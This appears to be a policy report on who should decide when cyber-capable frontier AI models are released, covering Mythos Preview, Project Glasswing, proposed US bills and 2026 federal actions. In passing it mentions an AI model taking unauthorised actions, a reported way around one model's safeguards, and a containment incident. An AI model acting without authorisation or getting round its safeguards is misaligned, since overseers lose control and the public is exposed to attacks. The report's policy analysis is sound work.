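# Government Control over When Cyber-Capable AI Models Are Released

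## Who decides when a cyber-capable AI model is released?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A cyber-capable model can find or exploit software flaws well enough to matter in real attacks. By the spring of 2026, at least two American developers had built cyber-capable frontier models. In a general release, a developer offers a model to the public, either as a hosted service, which it can later restrict, or as downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which it cannot take back.

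Developers have mostly chosen the date of general release themselves. Some researchers, lawmakers and even developers now want a government to choose it for cyber-capable models, or at least to be able to refuse the developer's date. They disagree about whether an official should base that decision on the model itself, on how much time has passed, or on how well hospitals, banks and utilities could withstand attacks that use the model.

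### How a flaw becomes an attack, and how people repair it

Software flaws are programming mistakes. Many are minor, but some let an outsider do things the programmer never intended. For example, a program that fails to check the length of an incoming message may let the sender overwrite part of the machine's memory. To use such a flaw, an attacker must find it and develop an exploit, which is the exact input that crashes the program or makes it run the attacker's own code. The research group Epoch AI treats these as separate abilities. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered flaws, and high-end exploitation has taken expert operators a lot of time.

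Repairing a flaw is slow because it takes many steps. The software's maker has to learn of the flaw, reproduce it, write corrected code (a patch) and check that the patch breaks nothing else. Then every organisation that runs the software has to test the patch on its own machines and install it, usually while keeping a service running. Administrators have reason to be careful with updates. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the standard example, a faulty 2024 update from the security firm CrowdStrike that disrupted airports around the world. Just Security puts the usual lag between publishing a patch and installing it at weeks to months. During that lag the patch helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new and see what the maker changed.

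A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people who could fix it, so they have had zero days to work on it. Even a diligent hospital has no patch to install. Researchers who find a zero-day usually follow coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, allow time for a patch, and then publish the details. They often set a deadline to keep the maker from delaying.

Coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw keeps it quiet while the maker fixes it, depends on the flaw being hard to find. If only a handful of experts could have spotted it, one finder's silence keeps it mostly secret. The general release of a cyber-capable model weakens that assumption because anyone with an account can start looking for the same flaws on the same day. For the makers of the affected software, releasing the model is then much like publishing every flaw it can find, except those that the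 developer's safeguards keep users from finding.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

This became a practical question on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model to find thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic described several of the flaws in detail, and the model had found nearly all of these without human steering. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated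 testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

Anthropic reported these flaws to the software's maintainers and waited for them to release patches before describing the flaws publicly, a practice called coordinated disclosure. For many other flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash and promised details once a fix was in place. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document that reveals none of its contents but lets the company prove later what it knew.

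Outside testers broadly agreed with the company's account of its own model, which it had an interest in making impressive. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up over earlier frontier models, with larger gains on simulated attacks that take many steps. According to Help Net Security's summary of the results, *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. This is less reassuring for a small hospital than for a large bank, because the hospital is less likely to have a hardened network.

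Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to build exploits than its ability to find flaws. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that the model could turn flaws into working components and combine them into complete attacks, and that this was a primary reason for avoiding a general release. Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which ordinary customers also pay for, so the company could not easily remove the hacking ability and sell the rest.

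So Anthropic gave the model to trusted partners, organisations that receive a model before general release, usually to find and repair flaws. It called this Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The patch window is the time between defenders' first access to a model and its general release.

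Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supplied the best-known figure for what defenders can do with such a window. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla as saying that an earlier Anthropic model led to fixes for 22 security flaws in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 in Firefox 150. In a post quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*, Mozilla said that an elite human researcher could have found any of the flaws. The newer model increased the number that a team could find and fix in a short time.

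Firefox is close to a best case, though. Mozilla has security engineers, controls the code it repairs, and can send updates directly to users' machines. Just Security points to schools, hospitals and utilities that cannot afford strong defences and still run old systems that have no patches. The 271 repairs are good evidence that a capable software maker can use early access well, but we can't infer much from them about how fast a water utility would become safe.

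Anthropic said that releasing models of this class at scale required better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. The partners' progress with repairs did not decide when the restriction would end, and Anthropic set no target for the number of flaws to be fixed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that on 9 June, nine weeks after the April announcement, the company offered the public Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking. The release came about four weeks before Anthropic's own deadline for reporting publicly on what it had learned from Glasswing.

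The restriction leaked, too. At least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to Just Security.

### OpenAI's wider release

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest American rival, made nearly the opposite choice that spring with a model of similar ability. *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to every customer who wanted it and relied on safeguards to stop the model from handing out zero-day exploits. Such safeguards also obstruct honest security work, since a defender testing a network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. OpenAI therefore ran a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which loosened the safeguards for security workers who verified their identity. Those who proved that they were legitimate defenders could get specialised models with stronger cyber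 skills and fewer restrictions.

The companies' different release policies did not reflect a difference in danger. Uren notes that the AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 might be better than Mythos at cyber tasks. Each company had a sensible reason for its choice. A wide release reaches defenders that a list of fifty organisations would miss, while a narrow one relies less on safeguards that a clever user may get around. But software makers outside both programmes had to deal with the effects of the more permissive decision, whether or not they agreed with it.

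The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. By September both were releasing some models to selected partners first and slowing or pausing others, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In October Anthropic expanded its own verification programme for security professionals to three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing members into one tier.

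### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Developers were still setting their own dates at the end of the year. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, so the delay comes early in a model's development. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described it as a delay to a public release, whereas the Associated Press report in ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), correctly described it as a delay to pretraining.

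Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or getting the model to behave as people intend. Amodei also said that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if its progress by January fell short.

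Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Amodei wrote that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models.

All of these reasons concern the model and the company that holds it, and none depends on whether a hospital, for example, has installed its security patches. Guarded weights are harder to steal, an aligned model is less likely to take unauthorised actions, and a good classifier blocks more misuse.

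Anthropic has asked government for something similar. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Government agencies, or third parties they license, would carry out mandatory tests. According to ABC News, Amodei also wants a way to stop a developer from training or deploying a model if its abilities have passed a set level and its safety and security have not kept pace. In a June essay, he had compared the system he wanted to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft, and said it should include the power to block or reverse the release of models that fail.

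The proposal would also make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself. The wait restricts research inside the company but does not guarantee outside defenders anything about when the public, including attackers, will get the model.

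### Three kinds of release condition

A release condition is a rule that forbids the general release of a model until its developer, or someone else, has met an official requirement. The requirement can be a model test, a waiting period or a readiness condition, and on a given day the same model can meet one of these but not another. Suppose a developer finishes a hypothetical model, Heron, on 1 March and gives it to trusted partners that afternoon.

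Under a model test, the model itself has to pass an evaluation. Government testers spend April trying to get Heron to write a working exploit for a common hospital records program. If Heron refuses reliably enough, the developer may release it in May, even if every hospital in the country still runs the unpatched program.

A waiting period requires a fixed time to pass before release. If the law sets the period at 90 days from the partners' first access, the developer may release Heron on 30 May, regardless of how many flaws the partners have repaired.

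Under a readiness condition, a model can't be released until an official finds that named sectors can withstand its misuse. The rule might require nine in ten large water utilities to have installed patches for the flaws Heron's partners found. If only six in ten have done so by December, Heron stays off the market, regardless of how well it behaved in testing or how long its developer has waited.

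A developer can pass a model test by building better safeguards, and it can wait out a waiting period, but it cannot install patches at a water utility. A readiness condition therefore makes the release date depend on organisations that the developer does not run, some of which may lack the money or staff to act quickly. This is a serious objection to the condition, but the condition exists because those organisations are the ones an attacker would hit.

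By these definitions, Anthropic in 2026 held itself to something like a model test, which it both set and graded. Glasswing added a patch window, but with no fixed length and no finding about readiness at the end.

### Why move the decision to government?

The argument begins with the fact that a developer collects the revenue from a release, while much of the damage from an attack falls on people outside the company. These people, such as patients whose hospital loses its records, have no say in the release date. Economists call such a cost an externality, and they usually expect a company to give it too little weight, even if the company means well.

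Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* describes how Anthropic alone decided to withhold Mythos Preview in April 2026. No regulator or government could have stopped it from releasing the model. The next developer to reach that level might release its model quickly and broadly, or publish the weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model. Federal policy since then has not closed this gap. Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary government access to models before release but, as Quartz (2026) notes, does not make review mandatory.

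Competition makes the problem worse. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and ABC News also reports his estimate that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A developer that waits alone risks losing customers, and its wait may do little for safety. In the spring, while Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group, anyone could sign up for GPT-5.5. Anthropic had earlier used this reasoning to defend dropping a promise to stop training models that crossed certain danger thresholds. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, it argued that one developer's pause could leave the world less safe if others continued without strong safeguards. A rule that binds every developer removes most of that excuse, at least for companies the government can regulate.

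It is less certain than the argument suggests that a developer that waits will lose heavily to rivals. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News, but one day's trading is weak evidence, and investors' reactions may not match customers'. The delay was also milder than it looked. A TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) explains that smaller-scale research continued and would recover part of the lost time. Still, the episode suggests that a market leader can choose to wait briefly without serious harm. It is little evidence about the effects of a wait long enough for utilities to replace old equipment.

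There are also reasons for a government not to intervene. Delay keeps models from people who would benefit from them, and Ee and Kraprayoon add that restricted access makes a developer's claims about its model harder to check. Uren argued in May that officials should first watch and learn, since they did not yet know how many zero-days each new model found or whether software makers were patching them. This was a fair argument against writing rigid rules in a hurry, but a weaker one for leaving the decision with developers, who had no better answers to those questions and much more to gain from an early release.

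Even if governments should make the decision, it remains open which release condition they should impose. The worry about rivals supports any rule that binds them all equally, including a simple waiting period. The worry about outsiders requires more, because a patient's exposure depends on the hospital's systems as well as the model's safeguards. Just Security makes the argument about outsiders, but it asks for regulators who can test a model before deployment and withhold it if the risk is unacceptable. Such a test would address the hospital's own defences only indirectly, if at all.

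## What rules have been proposed?

Most proposals for government control over the release of frontier models come from the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. They can be compared by what happens when the government does nothing. If a developer needs a licence, a slow or understaffed agency holds the model back. If officials can only forbid a release, the developer can go ahead unless they object in time. Most of the bills that members of Congress wrote in 2026 take the second approach, and several apply only in an emergency.

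None of the proposed rules is law. AI bills were still in committee in December, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### Two bills from before Mythos

The most detailed proposal is more than a year older than Mythos Preview. In December 2024, Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator for Utah, and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an under secretary whom the President would appoint with the Senate's consent.

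The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. A model also had to be accessible to users in the United States, and either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber. The requirement that US users have access is odd, because the bill was about models that nobody outside the company can use yet. A court would presumably have had to read it as covering models due to be released to American users.

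The office would design an evaluation, and the developer would run it on its own model. The evaluation would measure how far the model raised chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks above a baseline of what a person could do without any covered frontier model. The developer would then send the results with written notice that it wanted to deploy. The under secretary could then open a review, demand more material, and judge whether the developer had done enough to stop the model from producing dangerous outputs. If not, the under secretary could prohibit deployment and would have to explain why.

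This test is stricter than it looks because it compares a model with a person working without any frontier model. Suppose that Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, writes exploits no better than a rival model already on sale. Releasing Heron would add little to the danger, but the under secretary could still prohibit it because Heron would far outperform such a person. The rule makes sense because otherwise one careless release would lower the standard for every later model. It would have been awkward in the spring of 2026, though, when any customer could use GPT-5.5.

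Suppose that Heron's developer gives notice on 1 March and the under secretary accepts it that day. Any review must finish within 90 days, by about 30 May, and the developer must hear the result within another five days. If the result is a prohibition, the developer can ask for a second review and can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, each with its own 90-day limit. If it tried one after the other and lost both, it would get its final answer in early December. The bill provided no appeal to a court.

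These deadlines bound only the officials. The bill banned deploying a model only if the under secretary had already prohibited it. If the under secretary never opened a review, or opened one and let the deadline pass, the developer could lawfully release Heron. It could apparently release it as early as 2 March, the day after giving notice, unless the Secretary had used a separate power to make rules about timing. After release, the government might still get the company to withdraw a hosted model, but not downloadable weights.

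The bill's definition of deployment includes providing access to a model outside the developer's custody, so it would probably have covered Anthropic sharing Mythos Preview with Apple, Microsoft and the other Glasswing partners. A ban on deployment would then have kept the model from defenders too.

Under Romney's bill, anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison. The office could have fined violators up to $1 million a day for other breaches. Romney introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed without a vote.

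In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but put the Department of Energy in charge. Developers would have to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and anyone who did would be fined at least $1 million a day.

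This bill was stricter than Romney's in that no developer could skip the programme. But it made release depend only on taking part, so a developer that cooperated fully and got alarming results could still release its model.

### The bills of 2026

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support an AI bill that would override state laws. According to LawAI, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the announcement of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities motivated her to join him. In June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which covered cybersecurity, research and the workforce as well as frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

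In July the two introduced the frontier-model part separately as the FRONTIER Act. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the June draft let a developer publish its report either before deploying a model or at the same time. A hospital's security team might therefore first read about a model's risks on the day attackers got access to it.

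The government's power to stop a model would depend partly on reports from auditors called Independent Verification Organizations, private companies licensed by the government and paid by the developers they audit. According to Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, an auditor that determines a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that neither an auditor nor an official would have to decide beforehand whether a model should be released.

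Depending on how the final definitions are worded, the word "imminent" could mean that an auditor who foresees serious harm from a cyber-capable model doesn't have to report it. For example, a model might help criminals shut down forty small hospitals over a year, one at a time. The total harm would be terrible, but at no point would a single catastrophe be about to happen.

In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that he also wanted new language on keeping models contained, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In mid-September, Rep. Lori Trahan was still pressing for action, and the title of her office's release, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to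 Act Immediately* (2026), suggests that House leaders had not yet acted.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to evaluate a model before release. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, both attacks and defends networks. It would evaluate the model's potential use in cyberattacks and in developing chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This requirement conflicts with the voluntary approach of President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which rules out compulsory licensing.

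The NSA is probably better placed than any other agency to judge whether a model can hack. But Mills describes only a duty to give the agency access, and mentions neither a standard that the model must meet nor a power to refuse release. If the law required only access, the NSA could conclude that Heron writes excellent exploits, and the developer could still release it the next day without breaking that law. If the developer instead had to wait for the NSA to finish and the NSA had no deadline, a short-staffed evaluation team could delay a harmless model for months. A bill of this kind needs a rule for what happens when the agency doesn't respond more than most bills do, because its effect could range from a review that can't stop a release to an indefinite ban.

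A group of senators has discussed giving the government explicit power to block the release of certain models it judges unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Under their draft, a company could challenge the government's decision in federal court. The draft would also create a duty of care, a legal obligation for developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. In September the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, and they still disagreed about who would run the tests.

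It isn't clear whether this draft would cover hacking. Cruz wrote publicly about working on catastrophic risks that involve biological or nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would not block a model that was dangerous only to computer networks. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

The AI Kill Switch Act deals with models after release. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its most advanced models. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer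 to use those means on a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. This power would apply in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Developers would also have to report incidents (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026).

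A kill-switch requirement leaves the release date to the developer once the switch is built. It is still a useful addition to a release rule, since officials will sometimes learn only after a model's release that they should have blocked it. But the switch works only while the developer controls the machines running the model, so the Secretary could not use it to shut down an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

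The newest proposal also relies on emergency powers. In November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy outlined a SAFE AI Act, with the bill text to follow. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes compulsory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, and authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Her remark suggests testing models before release, but the power to stop a model, as Jacobs describes it, is for emergencies.

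The table compares the bills on the points that matter most to a developer waiting to release a model. A dash means the accounts cited above mention no such term.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What must be shown, and by whom | If the agency stays silent | Penalty | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill (2024) | More than 10^26 operations, plus general-purpose or high-risk use | Under secretary in Commerce | Developer evaluates its model and shows enough protection against dangerous outputs | Developer may release | Up to 10 years in prison for deploying a prohibited model; up to $1 million a day for other breaches | Second review; Secretary of Commerce |
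| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Department of Energy runs the tests | Developer takes part and supplies material on request | A developer that complies may release | At least $1 million a day | None specified |
| American AI Security Act (2026) | The most powerful models | NSA evaluates; power to refuse – | Developer gives the NSA full access | – | – | – |
| Senate negotiators' draft (2026) | The most advanced capabilities | Government; tester not settled | Developer designs its products to prevent catastrophic risks | Release appears to go ahead unless the government blocks it | – | Federal court |
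| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Large frontier developers | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | Developer undergoes audits and publishes reports; auditor reports imminent catastrophic risk | Developer may release | – | – |
| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | The most powerful systems | Secretary of Homeland Security | Developer keeps the means to shut the model down | Model keeps running | – | – |

Any of the 2026 bills that don't pass by early January will lapse when this Congress ends, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Newsweek reports that Democrats will then take the majority in both chambers. Thune will no longer be majority leader and Cruz will lose his committee chair, which makes their draft's future especially uncertain. The House bills may do better, because Moran and Beyer, who each sponsor one of the proposals above, are helping to launch a House caucus on AI safety.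 Amodei expects the next few months to be "an intense time for AI legislation".

### Plans from outside Congress

Anthropic has put forward two plans that differ a lot in strength. Its Advanced AI Framework follows the example of aviation, as Amodei's June essay did. In October, though, The Next Web reported that the company had been circulating a draft bill in Congress. Under this draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

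An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a plane is fit to fly before the regulator approves it. The regulator doesn't have to prove in court that a crash is imminent. Anthropic's draft bill would put the burden of proof on the government instead, so a developer could release a model unless the government gathered evidence and won in court. A hearing would protect developers from vindictive officials, but it would suit a sudden emergency better than the ordinary case, in which a model is somewhat too good at hacking and nobody can yet identify a victim.

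OpenAI's plan also provides for an evaluator, who could not block a release. An unfavorable result might still embarrass a company into delaying release, at least if it became public. It would probably have less effect on a company that expected a rival to release first.

The software industry, which has to write many of the patches, prefers that developers voluntarily release models in stages. This would give some defenders a patch window much like the one in Project Glasswing. As with Glasswing, the developer could decide how long each stage lasted or skip the stages.

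Sexton wants a compulsory review before launch to determine whether a model is safe to release. A model that failed could not go to the public. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, or licensed private auditors. Either would consult agencies that hold classified information. Any decision to block a model would have a time limit and be as reversible as possible. Releases would also come in tiers, with trusted defenders of critical infrastructure getting access first.

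Sexton sees problems with both kinds of reviewer. CAISI could handle secrets and would have clear authority, but choosing it would put the decision in the executive branch, where a White House could misuse that power. Private auditors would be further from the White House, but they would depend on fees from the companies they judge and could end up approving models without real scrutiny.

An older plan relies on warning instead of permission. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues, proposed a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous AI abilities. A developer or tester who found that a model could, for example, write exploits would tell a coordinator, who would pass important reports to government agencies and others able to prepare a defence. The plan extends coordinated disclosure from single flaws to whole abilities. It would have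 given defenders more time before Mythos Preview, but it would not have obliged Anthropic to hold the model back while they prepared.

### Model tests, waiting periods and readiness

Nearly all of the proposals that could stop a release before it happens are model tests. Romney's bill, the Senate draft, Anthropic's Framework and Third Way's plan all depend on some judgment about the model or its safeguards. The Hawley–Blumenthal and Gottheimer–Lawler bills also belong in this group, although they are closer to requiring that a model be tested than requiring that it pass. The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI outline also depend on how dangerous the model is.

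None of the congressional bills described above sets a waiting period. The 90 days in Romney's bill are the most time the official may take, and a developer would not have to wait the full period. Phased rollouts and early access for defenders create a patch window, but the software industry's version is voluntary. Sexton gives no minimum length for the defenders' tier, so a few hours of early access might satisfy it.

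None of these proposals, in Congress or outside it, contains a binding readiness condition. Under each one, a developer could release a model that met every requirement even if an official had just found that most of the country's hospitals could not withstand the model's misuse.

Rep. Josh Gottheimer has come closer than any other member of Congress to proposing a readiness condition. His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), written on the day of the June order, says that powerful models with dangerous capabilities must be shared with the government and "relevant critical infrastructure entities" before release. A rule like this would include water utilities in the release process, which almost none of the bills do. But the developer would comply just by granting access, even if a utility did nothing with the model or had nobody on staff who could use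 it.

Third Way's first tier for infrastructure defenders has the same limit, though it would come with a compulsory review. Cybersecurity Dive describes a bill that would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examine the security of open-source software, much of which runs inside commercial products. The audit would at least cover software that attackers target, and not only the model. But Cybersecurity Dive does not mention tying any model's release date to the audit's results.

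Under Romney's 2024 US Senate bill, the review would have covered the developer's results, safeguards and compliance with the law. The under secretary also had to coordinate the office's work with other agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects US civilian networks. Officials who know how badly hospitals patch their systems would therefore have been available for the review. But a CISA official's warning that hospitals needed six more months to patch would have had no obvious place in the decision.

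This gap is understandable because lawmakers usually regulate the company that makes a product, not the people the product might harm. Many of the bills also cover biological and nuclear risks, for which there is little like a software patch. A readiness condition makes most sense for cyber risks, because defenders can use the same model as attackers to fix flaws before they are exploited.

### For and against pre-approval

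Pre-approval means that a developer needs the government's permission before releasing a model. It usually takes the form of a model test, but a readiness condition would also be pre-approval, since an official would have to find that the condition was met before the release. The general arguments about pre-approval therefore apply to both.

The fullest case against pre-approval is Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology. Castro wrote it in May 2026, when the White House was considering an order that might have required developers to prove their models safe. Sexton made Third Way's case in August, after the government had used export controls against Anthropic's models. Castro and Sexton disagree partly because of what happened between May and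 August.

Sexton compares AI models to medicines, nuclear technology and cars, saying the United States already vets all three before the public gets them. The example of cars is weak, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, but the other two hold. Castro thinks the comparison with medicine is wrong because a drug is a physical substance that enters the body, while a model is an information product, closer to software or publishing. American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards, and Castro would treat AI similarly.

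Punishment afterwards works if someone can find the offender and repair the damage. A newspaper that defames someone is easy to find and can pay damages, but a ransomware gang may be in a country that won't extradite its members, and compensation doesn't help a patient whose operation was delayed by the attack. Castro is right that a model is mostly information, but an exploit is mostly information too. The comparison with publishing is weakest for a model that can produce a working attack on request, which is the kind this report covers.

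Castro's point about speed is stronger. Developers often release new models within months, while Castro says the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. Sexton concedes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act. If reviewing AI models took that long, requiring pre-approval would in practice ban them, because every model would be obsolete before it was approved.

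A law can set a deadline for reviews. Romney's bill allowed 90 days for the first review, compared with the nine weeks Anthropic chose to wait in the spring of 2026. A 90-day delay is still a serious disadvantage for a company whose rivals are only a few months behind. If the same limit applied to every American developer, much of the competitive damage at home would disappear, but the damage from foreign competition would remain. Castro expects developers abroad to keep releasing models, including open-weight ones, under fewer constraints.

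Castro and Sexton come closest to agreeing on the risk that politics will influence release decisions. Castro warned that companies would face delays because of shifting political judgments, and pointed to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense). Castro wrote that the dispute would have looked much different if the government had been able to hold up the company's commercial releases. A month later the government restricted Anthropic's models without a pre-approval law. Sexton notes that the order followed another company's report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and asks whether officials would have treated OpenAI the same way.

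Castro was therefore right about the danger, but the episode weakens Castro's conclusion. Politics still entered the release decision without a pre-approval law, and officials were left to use a power that Congress had designed for something else, with no standard that a developer could read in advance. LawAI similarly objects to legally doubtful powers that give the affected company no due process. A statute with published tests, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal would give a developer requirements it could hold the government to.

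A pre-approval statute would not remove the government's older powers unless Congress limited them too, which Sexton's memo doesn't address. Without such limits, a developer could pass the new test in May and still receive an export order in June, so pre-approval would add an obstacle without making export orders more predictable.

Castro's last argument, and the most relevant to readiness, is that holding models back indefinitely would leave the real weakness in place. Critical systems already run insecure code and go unpatched, and attackers exploited them long before frontier models existed. Castro writes that AI "changed the economics of exploiting them", and therefore calls for radically improving cybersecurity.

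This argument works against an indefinite ban but is weak against a short delay, because a hospital that will be more secure in a year is still exposed on the day of release. A rule could require both the system repairs Castro wants and the model checks Sexton wants. A readiness condition would link the two by making the release date depend on the repairs. Neither author proposes this, and Castro would surely see it as another form of government permission.

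Castro and Sexton do agree that Congress should give CAISI more money, Castro for voluntary testing and Sexton for compulsory review. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Romney's bill authorised $50 million for its new office, which would have had to review models for hacking and four other kinds of danger. At its present size, CAISI would struggle to review every frontier model on a deadline. If it missed a deadline, the developer could release the model under most of these bills but not under a licensing system, whether or not the model was dangerous.

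## What did the US government do in 2026?

Congress enacted none of these bills in 2026, but by July federal officials had decided when customers could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. They relied on an older export-control law and requests that a company could in principle refuse. Meanwhile, the White House was setting up a review programme that it described as voluntary.

### The May draft

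The Trump administration was openly dismissive of AI safety policy when it took office, according to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*. Its approach shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. In early May, companies including Google and Microsoft agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, but the announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

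The White House also drafted an executive order, which President Trump was due to sign on 21 May. Under the text in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, a developer could choose to give the government access to a highly cyber-capable model for up to 90 days before giving it to "other trusted partners". The public might have waited longer, although CyberScoop described the period as 90 days before public release.

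Some of the companies in the talks wanted 14 days instead, according to a CNN report that ITPro cites. A former federal official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that earlier government evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies, which explained what they expected a model to do. Agencies now felt ready to test models on their own, which gave officials a reason to want more time. Two weeks isn't long for a team that has never used the model, particularly if it is looking for attacks that take many steps.

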